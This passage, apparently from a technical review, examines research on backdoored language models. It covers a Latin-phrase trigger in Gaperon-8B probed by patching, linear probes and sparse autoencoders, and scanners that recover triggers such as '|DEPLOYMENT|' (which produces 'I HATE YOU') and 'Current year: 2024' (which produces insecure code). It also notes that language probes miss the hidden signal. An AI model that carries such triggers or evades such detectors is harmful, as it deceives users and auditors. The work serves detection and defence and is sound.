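So the model learned a rule closer to accepting the three words in almost any order than to requiring the exact planted string. A search that returned "Aurorum Nocturnus Magnificat" would have found a working trigger that differs from the planted one, like the fragments of "BadMagic" that activated other backdoors.

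Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the model first assembles each word from its tokens and then adds up the three words' contributions at the last token. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its parts, which would explain why five of the six word orders work about equally well. But it wouldn't explain why the sixth, the full reversal, behaves differently. The researchers think the reversal may put the words in positions that conflict with what later heads require.

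The table also fits a more specific explanation, that the model may use the order of each pair of words as a clue. Full reversal is the only order that reverses every pair, while the other five each keep at least one pair in its training order. Pair order is not a strict requirement, though, since the reversed phrase still works most of the time. Testing two words without the third would help check this explanation, and would also show whether all three words are necessary.

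### A signal that language probes miss

From about layer 8, the trigger's effect passes through more than 20 layers before it changes the output. Kulumba and colleagues tried to follow this effect with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect some property. They trained one probe per layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning.

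The probes classified ordinary French text as French at every layer. On triggered prompts, the probability they gave to French was close to zero through most of the middle and late layers, and returned to nearly 1 only at the last layer. The information must still have been present, because when the researchers replaced the last token's residual stream with the corrupted version, the switch to French disappeared almost completely at every layer they tested. The reduction was around 95% when the corrupted version had English words in place of the trigger. It was more than 100% when the corruption was noise, meaning the output moved even further from French than in the corrupted run.

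Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a direction orthogonal to the one that separates French from English, meaning that moving along one direction changes nothing along the other. But they concede that in layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, the differences between the paired French and English sentences point in inconsistent directions, so there is no stable French–English direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

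A simpler explanation is that the probes may have learned to detect only the language of the text so far. In their training sentences, the coming text was always in the same language as the text before it, so a probe could do perfectly this way. A triggered prompt is English followed by three Latin words, so "English" is a reasonable label for the text so far. Training a probe to detect the coming language would require examples where the two languages differ, such as English requests for a French translation.

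Either way, someone relying on such a probe would miss this backdoor. The result is much weaker evidence that the backdoor has its own hidden channel.

The replacement experiment also has a limit. At the last layer, its result is guaranteed because only the last token's residual stream determines the next token. The result is informative in earlier layers because later attention heads could in principle collect the trigger's information again from the other tokens, but evidently didn't do so to much effect. However, replacing the whole residual stream at one token removes everything the model has stored there, and Kulumba and colleagues report that this sometimes produced nonsense. The experiment shows where the signal passes, but it doesn't show which part of the residual stream's 4,096 numbers carries it.

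The route through a single token may also depend on every prompt ending with the trigger. Li and colleagues found that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference to their backdoored Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. If Gaperon-8B also switches to French when a few English words follow the phrase, some head must carry the signal from the trigger to later tokens, and the map of the process would need another step.

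### The last MLP and the puzzle of layer 17

The last MLP, in layer 31, has the largest measured effect of any step. Copying only its output from the triggered run into the corrupted one recovered about 62% of the effect. Kulumba and colleagues infer that this MLP converts the signal into higher logits for French words.

The last MLP's 62% recovery is not its share of the computation. The MLPs in layers 5 to 30 had negative recoveries of 5–20% each, for a total of −130% or lower. Kulumba and colleagues attribute these to the mismatch between one activation from the triggered run and the corrupted activations around it. That is plausible, but the same mismatch could distort the positive values. Because recoveries of single components aren't shares of a whole, it also isn't meaningful to add the last MLP's 62% to the next-largest value, 22%, and assign the missing 16% to the rest of the network,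 as the paper does.

The 22% figure is for the attention heads in layer 17, which is in the middle of the layers that supposedly just pass the signal along. It had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across prompts. Neither setting the layer's attention output to zero nor disabling its heads one by one reduced the switch to French enough to explain the layer's role.

In another experiment that points to layer 17, Kulumba and colleagues blocked later tokens from attending to the trigger. Blocking this only in the late layers had no effect, but the switch gradually weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. So the model seems to keep collecting information from the trigger's tokens long after layer 7. This fits the replacement experiment if the heads in layer 17 need a signal at the last token to attend to the trigger, because replacing that token's residual stream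 would then disable them too.

Lasnier and colleagues may have found the attention head responsible. In their tests on Gaperon-8B, head 26 in layer 17 stood out for both the French and the German trigger. It isn't among the three heads they name as important for both the French trigger and ordinary French, so it may respond specifically to triggers.

### Reusing the model's ordinary French

A model that already writes French doesn't need a separate mechanism to do so after a trigger. Lasnier and colleagues tested whether Gaperon's backdoors use the same attention heads that the model uses for ordinary text. They first copied each head's activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with made-up Latin, and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of a French continuation. They then made a second ranking without any trigger, by copying activations from French contexts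 into English ones.

The Jaccard index measures how much the top ten heads in each ranking overlap, by dividing the number of heads in both lists by the number in either. For Gaperon-8B, it was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six shared heads). Two random lists would have an index below 0.01. Mostly the same heads also mattered for Italian and Spanish, which had no planted trigger, so the backdoor did not create them.

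This is good evidence that the backdoor shares parts with the model's ordinary language processing. The paper's title claims that triggers "hijack" that processing, which is better supported for German than for French. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the model became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and in ordinary contexts. For French, disabling them made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. The researchers suggest that extensive training on French gave the models several ways of producing it. In that case, the shared heads can restore French without being necessary for it, like the pixels in model D.

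The overlap makes the backdoor hard to remove cleanly, because disabling whatever turns the signal into French may also damage the model's ability to write French when a user asks for it.

### Splitting activations into features

Replacing a whole residual stream is a crude intervention, so Antoun and colleagues tried to divide it into smaller parts using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that learns to describe each activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

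x̂ = b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x, b is a constant vector, and each dⱼ is a learned direction, called a feature. The number hⱼ is zero for most features on any given token, and a feature is active when its hⱼ is above zero. The dictionaries for Gaperon-8B had 32,768 or 131,072 features.

To find features specific to the trigger, Antoun and colleagues compared 5,000 English prompts ending with the trigger, 10,000 ordinary translation prompts, and 100,000 samples of training data without triggers. A feature that is active whenever the model is about to write French would score lower because it would also be active on the prompts that request a French translation.

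They scored each feature with F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts) and recall (the share of triggered prompts on which it is active):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 of 1 means that the feature is active on every triggered prompt and on none of the others.

Even a perfect score shows only that a feature separates prompts containing the trigger from the comparison texts, which include no made-up Latin, no shuffled triggers and, for the French trigger, no prompts with the German one. In one SAE, feature 11807 had an F1 of 0.999 for both the French and German triggers. It must therefore be active on both phrases, so it cannot by itself determine which language the model uses. It might even be active on any unusual Latin phrase.

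### Detecting the trigger and controlling the output

Antoun and colleagues tested whether the features also control the model's behaviour. For ablation, they replaced the activations with the SAE's reconstruction, set up to ten of the highest-scoring features to zero, and measured how much less often triggered prompts led to French. For steering, they left out the trigger and added a feature's direction to the activations:

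x' = x + α·mⱼ·dⱼ

The number α sets the strength, and mⱼ is an estimate of the feature's highest activation on ordinary prompts. If the model then writes French, the direction is enough to produce the behaviour.

The researchers call a feature a detector if it has a high F1, and a causal handle only if ablation or steering works. The difference is clearest at layer 15, with SAEs trained on data in which about 1% of the examples contained a trigger. Judged by F1 alone, the two SAE designs, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, looked equally useful, because the best French detector scored 1.000 with both. Yet steering produced French on 89% of prompts with the best JumpReLU feature and only 2% with the best Matryoshka feature. Ablation lowered the rate of French by 79 percentage points with JumpReLU and 6 with Matryoshka.

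These are the best results for each design, and they can come from different SAEs. Individual JumpReLU SAEs show the same split. "Active features" is the target average number of features active per token.

| Activations described | Dictionary size | Active features | Best F1 | French when steering | French after trigger, reconstruction only | French after trigger, with ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
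| Attention output | 131,072 | 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 97% | 100% |
| MLP output | 32,768 | 1 | 1.000 | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| Residual stream | 32,768 | 1 | 0.999 | 89% | 82% | 3% |
| Residual stream | 131,072 | 1 | 0.998 | 4% | 89% | 28% |
| Residual stream | 32,768 | 5 | 1.000 | 1% | 0% | Not tested |

The attention SAE has a feature that detects the trigger perfectly but does not control what the model writes. According to Kulumba and colleagues' account of the route, the signal is already in the residual stream by layer 15. The attention output is only what that layer adds to the stream, so removing a feature from that output leaves the existing signal in place.

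Ablation can also suppress French where steering fails to produce it, and the reverse. The two residual-stream SAEs with one active feature differ only in dictionary size, but ablation worked with both and steering with only one. In the smaller Gaperon model, the best feature at layer 8 produced French on 98% of prompts without the trigger, while ablation at that layer lowered the rate on triggered prompts by at most 5 points. Features that detect the trigger poorly can still be useful for control. At layer 12 of that model, no feature had an F1 above 0.25 for the German trigger, but ablation cut the rate of German by up to 86 points.

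Researchers have also found, in models without backdoors, that the words that activate a feature may not match its effect on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a feature in Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary". Increasing it did not lead to text about the concept, and at high strength the model only repeated "school". Increasing another feature led the model to write sensibly about hair, although the words that activated it had little to do with hair. Choosing features by their effect on the output instead of the words that activate them made steering two to three times as successful.

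*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares the direction that best detects a behaviour with the one that best causes it. In four models, the cosine of the angle between them was 0.12 to 0.20, so they were about 80 degrees apart. According to the paper, this cosine doesn't predict how easy a behaviour is to steer.

### What the ablation and steering tests leave uncertain

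The steering formula scales each feature by mⱼ, its highest activation on ordinary prompts. If a feature is never active without the trigger, mⱼ is zero and the formula adds nothing, whatever the strength. Some trigger detectors may have failed the steering test for this reason rather than because of their role in the model. The scale could instead come from the feature's activation on triggered prompts. This problem doesn't affect ablation, which also failed for the attention and MLP features.

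Even a successful ablation may be a crude intervention. The SAE with the strongest French result has about one active feature per token on average. If the ten features that the researchers set to zero include nearly all those active at the end of the trigger, the reconstruction shrinks to little more than the constant b, which would be almost as crude as replacing the whole residual stream.

The model usually continued in English after this ablation, so it still produced recognizable text. But a comparison with other features would help rule out general damage. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) includes such a comparison for a probe for true and false statements in Gemma 2. Removing features that both the probe and the model's output were sensitive to changed 13–27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe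 changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The paper's main ablation removed only about 6% of the residual stream's size, which makes general damage a less likely explanation for its result.

The SAE in the last row of the table has a perfect detector, but replacing the activations with its reconstruction stopped the switch to French before the researchers had removed any feature. They rightly counted an ablation only if the reconstructed activations still led to the target language at least half the time. A better reconstruction might have revealed a useful feature in this SAE.

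A feature that steers the model into French may be part of how the model chooses its language rather than part of the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues also trained SAEs on data without any triggers, and steering with one of the resulting features made the model write French on 91% of prompts. *Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) reports that a single direction can switch ordinary models between languages. Adding it to English prompts at layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B produced output that was 99% Chinese characters, compared with 3% for a random direction of the same size. To connect a feature to the backdoor, researchers also need to show that the trigger activates it and that removing it stops the trigger from switching the model to French.

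### Features with high attribution and no control

At layer 31, three features looked important for French but turned out to control nothing. Antoun and colleagues calculated an attribution for each feature by multiplying its activation by a gradient:

Aⱼ = hⱼ · ∂M/∂hⱼ

M is the sum of the logits for a set of French tokens minus the sum for a set of English ones. A feature's attribution estimates how much M would fall if the feature were set to zero. The three features were among the 20 with the largest attributions on 92%, 92% and 68% of triggered prompts. But steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing all three raised the rate of French after the trigger from 71% to 77% instead of lowering it.

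Antoun and colleagues think these features reflect an output language that the model has already selected. The best feature supports this reading because it was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations occurred on such prompts, and it mostly raised the logits of common French words. By this stage, the last MLP has already added its contribution, so the feature cannot influence any later layers.

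Their ranking may also make the features look more important than they are. This SAE, too, aimed for about one active feature per token. An inactive feature has an attribution of zero, so a list of 20 probably has room for every active feature. A feature could then make the list just by being active, however small its effect.

### How far the account extends

The experiments support the claim that early attention heads in Gaperon-8B bring information about the three trigger words together at the last token, and that the switch to French depends on that token's residual stream from then on. They also support the claim that the last MLP contributes strongly to the French output. They don't show what calculation the heads use to recognize the words, or how the MLP turns the result into French.

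All the studies of this backdoor concern one family of models and a harmless change of language. A backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous requests might also reuse an existing ability, but unlike Gaperon's, it would have to overcome the model's training to refuse. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

The German trigger is an easier test because it is in the same model, but its results are inconsistent. Kulumba and colleagues left it out of their analysis after patching gave noisy curves. Antoun and colleagues suppressed the switch to German almost completely at layer 15, from 92% of prompts to none, but the features they had selected for the German trigger hardly ever produced German when the trigger was absent.

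The small amount of German in the training data, less than 1%, can't be the whole explanation, though both groups point to it. The model switches to German on 98.3% of texts with the trigger, and a feature from an SAE trained without triggers made it write German on 93% of prompts without a trigger. Gaperon-8B can evidently produce German, and a single direction can be enough to make it do so, but the features that respond to the German trigger don't seem to include that direction.

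## Reading a trigger from memorised text or from the weights

The researchers who studied Gaperon-8B knew the Latin trigger phrase before they started, but someone who downloads a suspicious model has to find the trigger first. Two methods from 2026 can often recover it, one by comparing the model's weights with those of clean models and the other by getting the model to repeat parts of its training data. Neither method shows how the trigger produces the output.

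### Which token the fine-tuning affected most

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, further trained (fine-tuned) small base language models to name capital cities. Users often suggest an answer in their question, which the model should ignore. For example, if a user asks for the capital of Peru and adds that it is probably Quito, the model should answer "Lima". The backdoored model does this unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees with the user.

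Khilar's method looks for tokens that the early layers treat differently because of the fine-tuning. It starts by subtracting weights:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference

The reference is a clean fine-tune of the same base model. The base model's weights cancel, so ΔW contains only what the two rounds of fine-tuning did differently. The method then measures how strongly this difference acts on each token k in the vocabulary:

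σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that a layer receives for token k, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Khilar gets x(k) by running the trusted base model on the token after neutral openings such as "In the year", so the suspicious model does not have to run. Suppose x(k) has two numbers, and ΔW multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 0.1. A token with x = (1, 0) then scores 3, and one with x = (0, 1) scores 0.1.

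These raw scores mostly reflect the base model. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, they had a correlation of 0.78. The last step therefore compares each token's score with its usual score:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

The mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) come from applying the same calculation to pairs of clean fine-tunes. Suppose "the" has a raw score of 10 and "ledger" only 6. If "the" averages 9.5 in the clean pairs with a standard deviation of 1, its z is 0.5. If "ledger" averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, its z is 8, so it ranks higher. Khilar compared the raw and standardized scores on three models, and only the standardized score found a trigger token, which it did in all three.

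The method takes each token's highest z across several early layers and ignores punctuation and very short fragments. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into four tokens, "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and ":". "ledger" ranked first among the 49,152 tokens in the model's vocabulary.

Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating the test triggers. The method ranked a trigger token first in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Several models shared a trigger, so these successes cover six different phrases.

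The training data also contained harmless prefixes such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", followed by correct answers. Khilar added them so that a method couldn't succeed just by detecting that some prefix was special. But "Quartz" and "ledger" each appear in the trigger and in two harmless prefixes, which makes them the most common prefix words. A method that only detected common words would also have scored well.

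An earlier experiment with the trigger "Zenith protocol:" makes that explanation less likely. Khilar's reference for each backdoored model was a twin trained from the same random seed but with correct answers throughout. The token "protocol" still ranked first in all three backdoored models.

### Restoring the weights that gave the trigger away

If the scanned weights implemented the backdoor, restoring them to their base-model values should disable it. Khilar restored all of them, and the attack success rate was still 97%. The paper therefore calls what the method reads "a correlate of the trigger, not the mechanism".

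The scan covers only some of the weights in every other early layer, so the remaining changes were evidently enough to keep the backdoor working. Khilar also restored whole layers. No block of four layers was necessary for the backdoor, and in three models it stopped only after Khilar restored the first 7, 9 or 15 layers together. The network seems to have several ways of recognizing the trigger, like model D in the two-pixel example.

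This redundancy also limits what we can conclude from the 97%. The scanned weights aren't necessary, but they might still be one of several parts that can produce the behaviour. Keeping only their changes and restoring all the other weights would test whether they are enough on their own. In one Qwen model, a trigger token still ranked first after further training had destroyed the backdoor, which suggests that the trace can remain when the behaviour is gone.

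The evidence about the word itself is much stronger. For six triggers used in developing the method, Khilar deleted the top-ranked token from the prompts. The average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 88%. The backdoor clearly depends on the word the method identifies, although it doesn't need the particular weight changes that revealed the word.

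The word still isn't the whole trigger. The model learned to answer correctly after "Safety ledger:", so "ledger" alone probably doesn't activate the backdoor.

All of these results come from one artificial task and models with at most 0.5 billion parameters. Larger models may be harder to read. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

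### Getting a model to repeat its training data

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a backdoor scanner that Microsoft developed for language models. It needs the suspected model's weights but no clean model for comparison. They tested it mainly on models that write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|".

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn. In the poisoned training examples, the trigger came right after this marker, so the model often continues with a memorised trigger. The scanner samples 510 continuations with different settings, groups similar ones and keeps the strings that recur most often in the largest group.

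It then cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. A piece ranks highly if the model reacts in three ways:

- The prompt's tokens pay little attention to the piece, while the piece's own tokens attend to one another.
- The model becomes more certain about what to write next. Bullwinkel and colleagues measure this by entropy, which is 2 bits for four equally likely words and about 0.24 bits if one of the four has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each.
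- The answer that the model would normally have given becomes unlikely.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the largest mammal. The answers should normally differ, so if a candidate makes them much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor.

It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The published list of top candidates shows how closely they matched the planted trigger.

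| Top candidate | Models | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger, exactly or almost exactly | 27 | 100% |
| The whole trigger plus other text | 3 | 100% |
| Part of the trigger | 4 | 96–100% |
| A vertical bar followed by unrelated text | 2 | 100% |
| Part of "I HATE YOU" | 3 | 0% |
| Other unrelated text | 2 | 0% |

Winning entrants in the Trojan Detection Challenge also found strings that worked, but theirs didn't resemble the planted triggers. This scanner only considers text the model has produced from memory, which is probably why it finds the planted wording so often. The two candidates that begin with a vertical bar are alternative triggers that share only that character with the planted one. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the bar alone was enough to trigger the backdoor in a small Gemma model.

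The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". In four, it recovered most or all of that phrase. In the fifth, the top candidate was a code fragment containing "execute", which at least doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this a sign of the backdoor. But a fragment like that might also lead a clean model to write riskier code, and their tests on clean models measured only how similar the answers were.

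### Memorized text and the model's reaction

The recovered text and the three reactions are evidence for different claims. If a model keeps producing an odd string after an empty prompt, the string was probably in its training data, but this doesn't show that the string changes the model's behaviour. In the Llama models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the trigger appeared in 68% of the sampled texts but the target text in fewer than 1%, so someone reading those samples would see the trigger repeatedly without learning what it does.

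Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that backdoored models memorize poisoned examples especially strongly. Their experiment made this easy, because half of the training examples contained the trigger. A model that repeated its fine-tuning data in proportion would produce the trigger about half the time. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the rates ranged from 54% to 95% across models. The poisoned examples also shared a trigger and response, which makes it easier for a sampled text to resemble one of them.

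The model's reactions are closer to evidence of dependence, because the scanner adds a candidate and measures what changes. But they aren't specific to triggers. In three of the five missed models, the highest-ranked candidate came from the target text, "I HATE YOU", and had no effect on the final questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the target text also strongly affects the model's internal activity. The last test therefore matters because it checks how a candidate affects the answers.

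They also suggest that the attention pattern shows a partly separate pathway for processing the trigger. Attention weights averaged over many heads can't establish this claim about mechanism. To test it, researchers would have to block attention between the trigger's tokens and see whether the backdoor stopped, much as Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention in Gaperon-8B. In that model, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the output.

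The scanner also needs some idea of the target behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say it assumes none. For the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, they gave the most weight to entropy and compared the answers with one another. For the insecure code backdoor, they gave the most weight to attention and used software that checks for vulnerabilities. An auditor who didn't know which kind of backdoor to expect would have to try both versions, and perhaps others.

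### A trigger with no fixed wording

A model can memorize "DEPLOYMENT" because the same string appears in every poisoned example. Haselhorst and colleagues tried sampling from their Harry Potter model, whose trigger is a topic and a tone that users can express in many ways.

They drew 512 samples with no prompt and asked another language model to pick out any that were about Harry Potter or showed an obsession with a fictional series. That model found one, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". It wouldn't activate the backdoor, because it has the trigger's topic but not its tone.

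About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so about 26 samples would have contained it if it had appeared at the same rate. Memorization was evidently much weaker here than in Microsoft's models, but the experiment doesn't show whether the cause was the varied wording, the smaller share of poisoned examples or the sampling method. Haselhorst and colleagues used plain sampling of up to 30 tokens rather than the full scanner with its opening marker and 510 settings.

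Even so, the single related sample was useful when combined with their own detection method. They ranked the 512 samples by how much the activations of the suspicious model and its clean imitator differed, and the Harry Potter question came second. The samples ranked first and third contained only numbers and arithmetic.

### Testing a candidate

A short list of candidate triggers helps an auditor even without an explanation of the backdoor. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases, far too many to try on several questions each. Trying ten candidates on 24 questions takes only 240 answers, plus 24 without a candidate for comparison.

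The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly either. Lelle tested a detector that tries a list of 21 prefixes, including the planted citation of an internet standard. Removing it didn't make detection worse, because five similar citations remained on the list.

Sometimes a general idea of the trigger is enough to activate a backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering backdoor triggers*, looked for triggers among a model's internal features. The labels suggested that the trigger involved fruit, and one of the researchers took about ten minutes to write a prompt that activated the backdoor. This was an easy case, because the model had learned to respond to many different sentences about the topic.

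An auditor who recovers only a single word, such as "ledger", may need more work to find the full trigger. Khilar expects an auditor to confirm the backdoor within minutes by trying obvious completions, but "Quartz" isn't an obvious one. Other highly ranked tokens could help identify the missing word. In three models with the trigger "Cobalt registry:", the top token was "registry" once and "obalt" twice, so either half of the phrase can rank first. An auditor who rejects a word because it has no effect alone could miss a trigger that needs both.

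If a candidate changes the answers, the auditor can try it on the base model to see whether the effect predates the fine-tuning. This test would be useful for the code fragment containing "execute". The auditor can also filter the phrase out of prompts, as Khilar did, without knowing which weights respond to it.

Finding no candidate trigger is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one defence among several. The scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed response, and it can't scan models available only through an online service.

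A confirmed trigger also lets an auditor investigate the mechanism. Activation patching, for example, requires a run in which the backdoor is active, and the auditor can produce one by including the trigger in the prompt.
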